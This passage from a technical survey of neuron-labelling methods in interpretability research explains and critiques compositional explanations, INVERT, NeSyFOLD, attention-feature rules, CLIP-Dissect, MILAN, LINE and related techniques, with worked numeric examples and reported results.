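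| table AND white | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |
| (table OR sink) AND white | 60 | 70 | 0.86 |
| (table AND white) OR sink | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |

A search that keeps one candidate per step starts with "table", extends it to "table OR sink" and ends with "(table OR sink) AND white". That formula misses the ten sinks that aren't white. The perfect formula extends "table AND white", but the search had already dropped that candidate, which scored only 0.57. With a beam of two, the search keeps "table AND white" and finds the perfect formula. A wider beam makes this kind of failure less common but doesn't rule it out.

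Mu and Andreas used a vocabulary of 1,105 concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of that rise is automatic, because allowing more formulas can only improve the best fit to the same images. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

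Longer formulas also help distinguish a polysemantic unit from one that responds to a general property. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One such unit was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and they interpret it as a detector for vertical rails, a concept missing from the annotations. A person had to look at the pictures to see this, because the formula alone looks like a list of unrelated things.

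They also applied the method to a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were the presence of common words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the degree of word overlap between the two. Many units followed crude shortcuts. Unit 39 was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the network more likely to predict "contradiction". Mu and Andreas used this label to make the network fail. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly classified it as contradicting the first sentence.

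A similar edit worked on images. One unit that contributed to the category "swimming hole" had the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and when Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, several networks switched to "grotto". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises them for never validating whether their explanations are grounded in the model's behaviour. The edited inputs do test this at least partly, but only on chosen examples, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

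Their language results also show that a high IoU can be misleading. Unit 473 had a score of 0.586, far above typical scores for images, yet Mu and Andreas describe its function as unclear. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which must be true of most sentence pairs. If a unit is active on 60% of inputs, a formula that is true of every input has an IoU of 0.6. This problem is smaller for images because the threshold makes every unit active at only 0.5% of locations.

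Accurately labelled units can be associated with better or worse network performance. The scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated its well-explained units ($r = 0.31$). In the language network the correlation was negative ($r = -0.60$), presumably because a unit that a few words can describe is likely to rely on a shortcut.

### Guaranteeing the best formula

Nobody knew how often beam search missed the best formula, because checking every formula takes too long. With $c$ concepts, three connectives and at most $n$ concepts per formula, the number of candidates is

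$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 3^{k-1}\, c\,(c-1)\cdots(c-k+1)$$

With the 1,198 concepts in Broden and a maximum length of three, there are about 15 billion formulas, and the search must compare each one with the unit at every location. La Rosa and Gilpin calculate a total of $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in the original setting. They estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours per unit, but they seem to have allowed 0.005 seconds for each operation instead of each formula. At 0.005 seconds per formula, the search would take about 21,000 hours, or almost two and a half years, per unit, which is still impractical for a layer of 512 units.

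*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) made beam search faster and proved that it still returned the best formula inside the beam. La Rosa and Gilpin extend this guarantee to all candidate formulas. Their algorithm calculates how good a partial formula could become and discards it if even that isn't good enough.

In the invented example, "sink AND white" shares 20 locations with the unit. Extending the formula with AND or AND NOT can only remove locations, and the union always includes the 70 locations where the unit is active. Every such extension therefore has an IoU of at most 20/70, or about 0.29. Once the search has found "table OR sink" at 0.78, it can discard all of these extensions without evaluating them.

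The hard part is to calculate these limits cheaply. La Rosa and Gilpin separate locations with exactly one annotation from locations with several. The first kind allows exact counts: OR adds them up, AND removes them all, and AND NOT leaves those of the left-hand side untouched. For locations with several annotations, the algorithm calculates a range. If a unit is active at $m$ such locations, of which concept A covers $a$ and concept B covers $b$, then

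$$\max(a + b - m,\ 0) \;\le\; |A \text{ AND } B| \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

With $m = 100$, $a = 70$ and $b = 60$, the two concepts share between 30 and 60 of the active locations. Similar ranges for the inactive locations give an upper and a lower limit on the IoU. The algorithm continues with the candidate that has the highest upper limit and drops any candidate whose upper limit is below the best lower limit so far. It stops when no candidates are left. The upper limit may be higher than the true IoU but is never lower, so the search can't discard the best formula by mistake.

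La Rosa and Gilpin measured the average time per unit on 50 units, with a beam of five for the ordinary search:

| Annotations | Concepts | Do concepts overlap? | Guaranteed search | Ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 25 | no | 0.08 s | 2.77 s |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | no | 91 s | 450 s |
| Broden | 1,198 | often | 5,768 s | 5,929 s |

On Broden, the guaranteed search would need about 34 days to label a layer of 512 units one after another. A beam search that uses the new limits takes about two minutes per unit but lacks the guarantee. The guaranteed search is much slower for units that match no concept well, and for data where nearly every location has several annotations, as in Mu and Andreas' language task.

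La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas found by beam search with the best possible ones. On Broden, the two differed for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. La Rosa and Gilpin summarise this as 10–40% suboptimal explanations when concepts overlap. The figures include formulas that have the same IoU as the best one but connect the concepts differently. Without those ties, the shares are about 7%, 23% and 28%.

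The loss in score was small, so beam search was a good approximation if only the score matters. Among the units with different formulas, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. DenseNet had the most disagreements, and its averages were close to 0.04, the threshold Network Dissection uses for a detector, so many of its units may never have had a convincing label.

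Formulas with similar scores can still differ in meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. These are the two formulas from the invented example, and only the second matches a steel sink.

In one of the ties, beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The data can't support that reading because the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can test it.

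The guarantee covers less than the word "optimal" may suggest. The formula has the highest IoU among those that

- use only concepts from the given vocabulary, each at most once,
- stay within the chosen length, and
- join the concepts from left to right with OR, AND or AND NOT.

It also holds only for the given annotations and activation threshold, and it doesn't extend to images outside the probing set. A missing concept or a badly drawn mask changes which formula is best, and the algorithm can't detect either problem. The left-to-right form also excludes some natural descriptions, such as "(red AND car) OR (white AND house)".

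### Formulas from image-level labels

Compositional explanations require someone to mark every concept pixel by pixel. INVERT, the method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), requires only labels for whether each image shows a concept. It reduces each unit's response to one number per image, so it also works for units without a spatial map, such as those in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

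INVERT keeps the logical formulas and the beam search but replaces IoU with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x, y) \text{ with } f(x) < f(y)}{n_0 \, n_1}$$

Here $x$ runs over the $n_0$ images without the concept and $y$ over the $n_1$ images with it. Suppose two crosswalk pictures produce activations of 5 and 2, and three other pictures produce 3, 1 and 0. The first crosswalk activation is higher than all three of the others and the second is higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. AUC doesn't require an activation threshold, so it avoids the kind of arbitrary cut-off that affected the crosswalk results of Dalal and colleagues, although it has other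 weaknesses.

Bykov and colleagues mostly used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. They added 473 broader categories from WordNet, such as "truck", which restores some of the hierarchy that a flat list of concepts lacks. INVERT tends to choose very narrow labels, so the researchers can require a label to cover a minimum share of the images. When narrow labels were allowed, neuron 88 of ResNet-18 was labelled "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the label was roughly "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", which covered 1.6% of the images and had an AUC of 0.82. A person has to decide which description is better.

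Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known from the training task. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of these neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison favours INVERT, because these neurons give one number per image and the researchers had to make the masks for Network Dissection from bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, which already use masks, the methods were almost level, at 98.8% against 95.1% on one network and 95.2% each on the other.

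INVERT also gives each label a p-value, since AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had $p = 0.35$, while INVERT's labels all had $p < 0.005$. This helps rule out labels unrelated to the unit, but the p-value is too low for a label that a search has selected. Among 1,473 concepts, about seven would reach $p < 0.005$ by chance even if the unit responded to none of them. A fair test needs images that the search didn't use.

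A significant label can also be wrong. INVERT first labelled neuron 154 of ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks rely on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the data. The label then changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The search could find this label only after people had guessed what to look for. The same neuron is one of the three most strongly connected to the category "carton", so the network partly recognises cardboard boxes by the watermark.

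*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares the properties of six labelling methods and lists only three that need no auxiliary black-box model: Network Dissection, compositional explanations and INVERT. Anyone with the annotations can recalculate every score from these three methods.

### From units to decisions

A label for a single unit doesn't describe how several units work together. Bykov and colleagues combined three neurons by hand. They picked the neurons that best detected boats, houses and lakesides, and used the lowest of the three rescaled activations as a measure of "boat AND house AND lakeside". This measure detected boathouses in another dataset better than any of the three neurons did alone.

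*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) learns such combinations automatically and replaces everything after the last convolutional layer of an image classifier with a logic program. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, convolutional networks suit this approach because a single filter often detects a local visual concept.

The procedure first reduces each filter's response to an image to one number, and counts the filter as on if that number exceeds a threshold based on the filter's mean and standard deviation. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then searches the table for rules that sort the images into classes. Only at the end do the filters in the rules receive names. One example is:

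`target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

An image counts as a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on, the bed filter is off and the exception `ab1`, which other rules define, doesn't apply. FOLD-SE-M learns a general rule first and then looks for exceptions among the images that the rule gets wrong, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins". The `not` has the closed-world reading, so a condition counts as false unless it can be shown to be true.

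The rules are useful as an explanation only if they reach the same decisions as the network. Padalkar and colleagues call this agreement *fidelity*. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on few filters, and extracted rules again. In the table, size is the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Rule accuracy after retraining | Size after retraining |
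|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 | 0.67 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 | 0.44 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 | 0.85 | 99 |

A dozen conditions reproduce most of the network's decisions for bathrooms and bedrooms. But with ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so they can't explain how it decides. Padalkar and colleagues blame the step that converts activations to ones and zeros, which loses more information as the number of classes grows. Retraining makes the rules much shorter, but they then describe the retrained network, not the original.

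The names in the rules also deserve some caution. Padalkar and colleagues take the ten images that activate a filter most and compare the active area with hand-drawn masks. They call their score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the active area alone, so the score doesn't penalise labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for the "pet" unit. A filter can also receive several names, and when they checked the labels, they counted one as correct if just one of its several concepts was visible.

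Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, applied the method to vision transformers, which have no filters to serve as ready-made detectors. They added a layer of 128 neurons and trained it so that few neurons are active on any image, each activation is close to 0 or 1, and images of the same class produce similar patterns. As a result, little is lost in converting the network to rules. Accuracy was on average 5.14 points higher than that of an ordinary vision transformer, while the earlier method had lost about 10% relative to its own network. The average rule set shrank from 36 conditions to about 12.

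For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules achieved 99% accuracy:

1. If the "bed" neuron is on, the image shows a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if a neuron named after a water cooler, a tray, a refrigerator and a range is off, it shows a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if a second "refrigerator" neuron is on, it shows a kitchen.

The second rule makes sense only because the first has already removed the bedrooms. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" neuron did respond to beds, but the other two responded to mixed features, and they concede that some of the names are misleading. We should also expect such short rules, because the training encourages each neuron to respond to one class. The method produced about ten rules for ten kinds of room and 43 for 43 traffic signs. A rule like "it is a bedroom if the bedroom neuron is on" is correct, but most of the computation we would want explained happens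 before that neuron.

### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study that earlier stage in the small language model GPT-2, asking which features of the input cause a later feature to become active.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token. The better the match, the larger that token's share of the attention. The shares sum to one, and the head uses them as weights when it adds up the tokens' *values*.

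Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head and used an existing one for the input. For an output feature with direction $u$, and input features with directions $d_q$ and $d_k$, two numbers describe what happens:

$$\text{attention score}(q, k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k \qquad \text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned parameters of the head. The first score is high if a token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. The second is high if attending to $k$ activates the output feature. When both scores are high, they form a *skip-gram rule*. The paper's example is "Vancouver … speaks → English", in which the feature for "English" becomes active when "speaks" comes after "Vancouver", with any words in between.

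An *absence rule* arises when another feature draws attention away without activating the output, as "Montreal" could in the same sentence. In GPT-2, for example, one feature is active at the "com" in web addresses. The "com" token attends to the earlier "://", which has a value score of 0.119. If "twitter" appears in the text, it attracts more attention than "://" and has a value score of −0.007. Because this score is barely negative, "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention from "://".

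A label based on activating examples would probably be "ends of web addresses". Those examples wouldn't reveal the exception, because a reader can't see which word is missing from all of them. The rule comes from the network's weights, which contain the exception even if the examples don't. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of a distracting token before passages that normally activate a feature. Activation fell as they added more copies.

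It is less certain how common absence rules are. The paper gives two figures for the share of first-layer features with such a distractor, over a quarter and over a third, and elsewhere reports a majority, apparently for all layers together. The search considered only the strongest pair of features in each case, so these are rough estimates. A third type, *counting rules*, appeared in a few examples, such as a feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times.

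An input dictionary of 24,576 features allows about 600 million pairs, so the researchers narrowed these to 10,000 candidates per output feature before ranking them. They tested the skip-gram rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active on a passage. *Precision* is the share of predicted activations that are real, and *recall* is the share of real activations that the rules predict.

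Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking the pairs by their measured influence on the feature, rather than by the weights alone, gave higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still matched them less well.

The test was lenient in two ways. It used the passages with the highest activations as active examples and random passages as inactive ones, so few inactive passages resembled the active ones. It also gave a precision of 1 to any set of rules that predicted no activation at all. The true precision is probably lower than the curves suggest. Absence rules are one likely reason, since a skip-gram rule alone would predict activity at "twitter.com".

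A hundred rules are also a lot to read. In the first layer, a person can read each rule directly because its inputs are tokens. In later layers, the inputs are features without names, and the output features have no names in any layer, so a person or an automated method still has to name them.

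## Labelling vision neurons with vision and language models

Most symbolic methods for images need annotations. Neural labelling can work without them and take its labels from any list of words, because it uses a model that has already learned to connect words with pictures.

Supporters of labelling neurons with vision and language models argue that, even if the model is a black box, a wrong label should fail on new pictures, just as it would if a logic program had suggested it. Dalal and colleagues accept this in practice, since they use the same Google Images test for labels from concept induction, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. The argument holds only if the test doesn't share the labeller's mistakes, and some recent methods make such a test harder to arrange.

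### Matching words to pictures

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and another part does the same for a text. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. After training, the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding measures how well any text fits any image.

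CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Embed the probing images and the words, and calculate every inner product. The result is a matrix $P$ with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each one, averaged over locations if necessary.
3. Compare each word's column with the neuron's activations, and give the neuron the best-matching word as its label.

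An obvious way to do the third step is to take the cosine similarity between the column and the activations. This works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead use *weighted pointwise mutual information* (WPMI), which rewards a word for fitting the neuron's most activating images and penalises it for fitting those of every other neuron too. It starts by converting each row of the matrix into probabilities:

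$$p(t \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{a P_{i,t}}}{\sum_{s} e^{a P_{i,s}}}$$

Here $t$ is a word, $x_i$ is an image, the sum runs over all the words, and $a$ controls how strongly the best-fitting words dominate. If $B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most, the score is

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t), \qquad p(t \mid B_k) = \prod_{x \in B_k} p(t \mid x)$$

The term $p(t)$ is the average of $p(t \mid B_j)$ over all neurons $j$ in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for generic words.

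An invented example with four pictures, three words and a layer of two neurons shows the effect of the penalty:

| Picture | "crosswalk" | "street" | "bed" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossing without traffic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 5 | 1 |
| crossing with cars | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 4 | 3 |
| highway | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 | 5 |
| bedroom | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The three middle columns are the matrix $P$, and the last two are activations. With $a = 10$, the first two rows become probabilities of about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the highway row becomes 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Let $B_k$ contain each neuron's top two pictures, and let $\lambda = 1$. Neuron 1's pictures are the two crossings, so "crosswalk" gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

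| Word | Fit to neuron 1's pictures | Fit to neuron 2's pictures | Average | Score for neuron 1 | Score for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | log 1.6 = 0.47 | log 0.4 = −0.92 |
| street | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 | log 0.77 = −0.26 | log 1.23 = 0.21 |
| bed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | log 1 = 0 | log 1 = 0 |

"Street" fits neuron 1's pictures best, but it fits neuron 2's even better, so it doesn't distinguish neuron 1 from neuron 2. The penalty changes neuron 1's label from "street" to "crosswalk", while neuron 2 keeps "street".

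Pictures that don't activate neuron 1 affect the score for neuron 1 only if they belong to another neuron's top set. Adding a hundred crosswalk pictures that don't activate neuron 1 to the collection wouldn't change its label. Concept induction, by contrast, uses an explicit set of negative examples.

In most of their experiments, Oikarinen and Weng used a softer version of WPMI that doesn't need a sharp boundary around $B_k$. It gives each of the top 100 images a probability of belonging to the set. The probability falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the last.

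### Output neurons and hidden neurons

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, because the correct label for each of these neurons is the name of its category. With the 1,000 category names as the vocabulary, soft WPMI labelled 95.0% of the neurons correctly, ordinary WPMI 87.0% and cosine similarity 15.9%. They had chosen the settings for ordinary WPMI on these same neurons, so the figures may be slightly too high. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of the output neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the human annotations of the probing images. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

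A researcher can change the vocabulary just by editing a text file, and the choice greatly affects how accurate the labels are. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the labels for ResNet-50's output neurons were in meaning to the true category names, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.42 with 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the category names themselves. Researchers don't have an equivalent list for hidden neurons.

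The method can name things that are absent from the probing images. Using a collection without any dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It labelled one neuron "little blue heron" from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the pictures that CLIP places closest to a heron are also the ones that activate the neuron most. A method that counts overlaps with annotations can't do this, because every absent concept has an overlap of zero. However, such a label is a guess about images that nobody has shown the network, so it needs more testing than most.

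Output neurons are also the easiest case, since training gives each of them a named concept. For hidden neurons, two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 random neurons and judged whether the label matched. They accepted 65.5% of the labels, counting each "maybe" as half. The share ranged from 41% to 81.5% across layers and was highest in the earliest one. In a larger study with paid raters, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Labels picked at random averaged 2.61, which suggests that some raters were lenient.

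Both studies judged labels only by the most activating images, which can't reveal when a label is too broad, as in the comparison of "pet" and "animal" by Oikarinen and colleagues. Oikarinen and Weng noticed a related problem themselves. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them.

They also reported labels that named a whole object when the neuron responded to something simpler. One neuron in the first layer was labelled "zebra" but probably detects stripes, and another was labelled "underwater" but probably detects blue. The method missed that a third neuron responds more strongly to white backgrounds. This is partly because it averages the activations over the image and so ignores where the neuron is active. Even a perfect score would only be as reliable as CLIP is on the subject, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that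 the method may not work for specialised material such as astronomical images. CLIP's undisclosed training data and the list of 20,000 common words are further sources of bias.

### Asking GPT-4 what separates two sets

A language model can also do the work of a logic engine. In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) replaced ECII with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, but kept the task of finding what one set of images has and another lacks. GPT-4 received the names of objects that people had marked in the images, not the images themselves. The procedure still needs these annotations, but it no longer needs an ontology.

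Barua and colleagues used pairs of image sets, with eight pictures of one kind of scene in each set. Their prompt had these parts:

- the object names for both sets,
- a request for the seven concepts that best distinguish the first set from the second, at a middle level of generality,
- the object names again, because GPT-4 gave better answers when the long lists appeared both at the beginning and at the end.

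The middle level was meant to imitate the classes halfway up ECII's hierarchy. For a set of shop pictures with objects such as tomatoes, a cash register and shopping carts, GPT-4's concepts included "supermarket" and "produce section". GPT-4 connects the objects to these words through its training, whereas ECII can produce a word like "supermarket" only if its ontology contains the word and the word follows from the listed objects.

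Dalal and colleagues adapted the prompt to individual neurons. The first set contained the object names from the same activating images that ECII received. The second set covered only one non-activating image per class, because including them all would have made the prompt too long. They asked the model for the "top three classes of objects or general scenario" that the first set had and the second didn't, and kept one of the three. They set the model's temperature to 0 so that it always chose the most probable next word, which makes its answer nearly the same when the prompt is repeated.

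The reduced second set puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage. ECII can count how many of several hundred non-activating images contain a car, whereas GPT-4 had about ten such images, one for each kind of scene. A concept missing from those ten by chance would look distinctive even if it were common in the rest. GPT-4 also gives no derivation or score, so the only way to judge its answer is to test it. However, Barua and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's explanations to ECII's in 63% of choices, though they preferred human-written explanations to GPT-4's in 69%.

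### Writing a description instead of choosing a word

MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates free-form labels such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which are hard to express with CLIP-Dissect's words or a list of objects. It appeared at about the same time as CLIP-Dissect and uses the same criterion, weighted pointwise mutual information, but applies it to whole descriptions.

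MILAN uses two models trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the activating regions highlighted, and each described what the regions had in common. The first model estimates how likely a person would be to write a given description for a set of highlighted regions, and the second estimates how likely that description is regardless of the unit. To label a unit, MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions with the first model and uses the second to penalise generic ones.

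The developers tested MILAN on networks left out of its training and compared its labels with human descriptions using BERTScore, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional explanations 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison favours MILAN because it learned from descriptions in the same style, while the other two methods return single words or logical formulas. The scores are therefore better evidence that MILAN imitates human descriptions than that its labels are more accurate than those of the other methods.

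MILAN's mistakes come from the same training. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, and "similar color patterns" to one that responds to sea life. For a neuron that responds to crowds of spectators, it described the athletes in front of them. Kopf and colleagues think MILAN's use for other tasks is limited because it needs a special collection of descriptions. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need one, but it can only choose labels from a fixed list.

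The free-form descriptions were useful for searching a network. The developers compared classifiers trained on ordinary photographs with ones trained on photographs with all faces blurred for privacy. They searched the labels for words such as "face" and "eyes", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 213 neurons selective for human faces in the first group and 142 in the second, so blurring had reduced their number but not eliminated them.

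In another experiment, MILAN's developers trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct category name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random names, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. Using MILAN's labels, they found 300 neurons that respond to text, and switching off 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when they didn't use the misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to switch off. Switching off neurons without using the labels gained less than one point, so the labels had identified neurons that affected the classifier's decisions.

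### Revising a label after testing it

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN produce a label in a single pass, and anyone who tests the label can only accept or reject it. LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues published in April 2026, tests labels as part of its search for them. It combines Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model.

LINE keeps a scoreboard of labels for each neuron. The scoreboard starts with ten of the 1,000 ImageNet category names: the five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random ones, which encourage a wider search. The method then repeats four steps, usually ten times:

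1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label, with a short reason.
2. The image generator makes five pictures of it, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures.
4. The neuron's average activation becomes the label's score, and the label joins the scoreboard.

At the end, the language model proposes one more label that summarises the top three, and the label with the highest score wins. The record for the "pool table" neuron mentioned earlier shows what the loop can and can't do:

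| Step | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | pool table | 0.88 |
| start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The language model's first guess, that pool tables and gym equipment share a flat surface, clearly failed the test. Its next guess, "weightlifting", scored far higher than any earlier label. The next seven steps brought no improvement, and two of them repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell" from the starting list. The search stayed with gym equipment and never returned to the pool table, which had scored well and could point to a second meaning. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can miss such meanings in polysemantic neurons. A label can also fail because the generator can't draw it, as probably happened with "weighted axis", but a reader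 can see this in the saved pictures.

They tested LINE on 100 neurons in each of six networks and compared it with three other methods. One of these, Describe-and-Dissect, uses one model to caption parts of the activating images and a language model to summarise the captions. The first measure is the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. The second is the correlation, over a large set of real photographs, between the neuron's activation and the photograph's match to the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

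| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

A software fault lowered Describe-and-Dissect's results on two of the six networks, but the other comparisons are informative. More than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC came from scoring a handful of category names directly on generated pictures, before the loop began. The loop supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons and added 0.05 to the AUC, but it hardly changed the correlation.

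The AUC also favours LINE, because LINE looks for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the AUC then measures almost the same thing with pictures from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the other methods. More fundamentally, the AUC fails the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, who deleted half of a concept's labels at random to see whether the score dropped. Suppose a neuron is active on all 100 pictures of pets in a collection of 10,000 and on nothing else. The label "dog", which covers 50 of them, still has an AUC above 0.99, although its IoU is only 0.5.

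Correlation passes these checks, and LINE has the highest average on it too. But a correlation of 0.047 is so low that how well a photograph matches the label predicts almost nothing about the neuron's activation across the whole collection. Noise in SigLIP's judgements may explain some of this, and a neuron that barely activates on most images is hard to predict. Still, the results support LINE's labels mainly as descriptions of what activates a neuron most strongly.

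Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the activation of the corresponding neurons fell almost to zero. This is a better test than comparing different pictures, because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed other things, so a person had to inspect the results.

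### Near misses

Unlike these methods, *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, also from April 2026, directly addresses the confusion of things that usually appear together, such as spiders and their webs. It does this by adding near misses. If a neuron responds to cartons but the pictures that activate it most show cats in cartons, the near misses are pictures of cats without cartons, which count against the label "cat".

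The method finds such near misses automatically. For each of a neuron's 30 most activating images, it selects the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the neuron less than average. It then removes from the first embedding what the two have in common:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ are the embeddings of the activating image and its near miss, each of length 1, and $\gamma$ determines how much of the shared part to remove. Imagine embeddings with only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat". The activating image, a cat in a carton, is (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" fits it better than "carton". The near miss, a cat alone, is (0, 1). The inner product is 0.8, and with $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), which leaves only "carton". With $\gamma = 0.5$ the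 result is (0.6, 0.4), which still favours "carton". The method adds up these vectors for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the word whose embedding fits the sum best.

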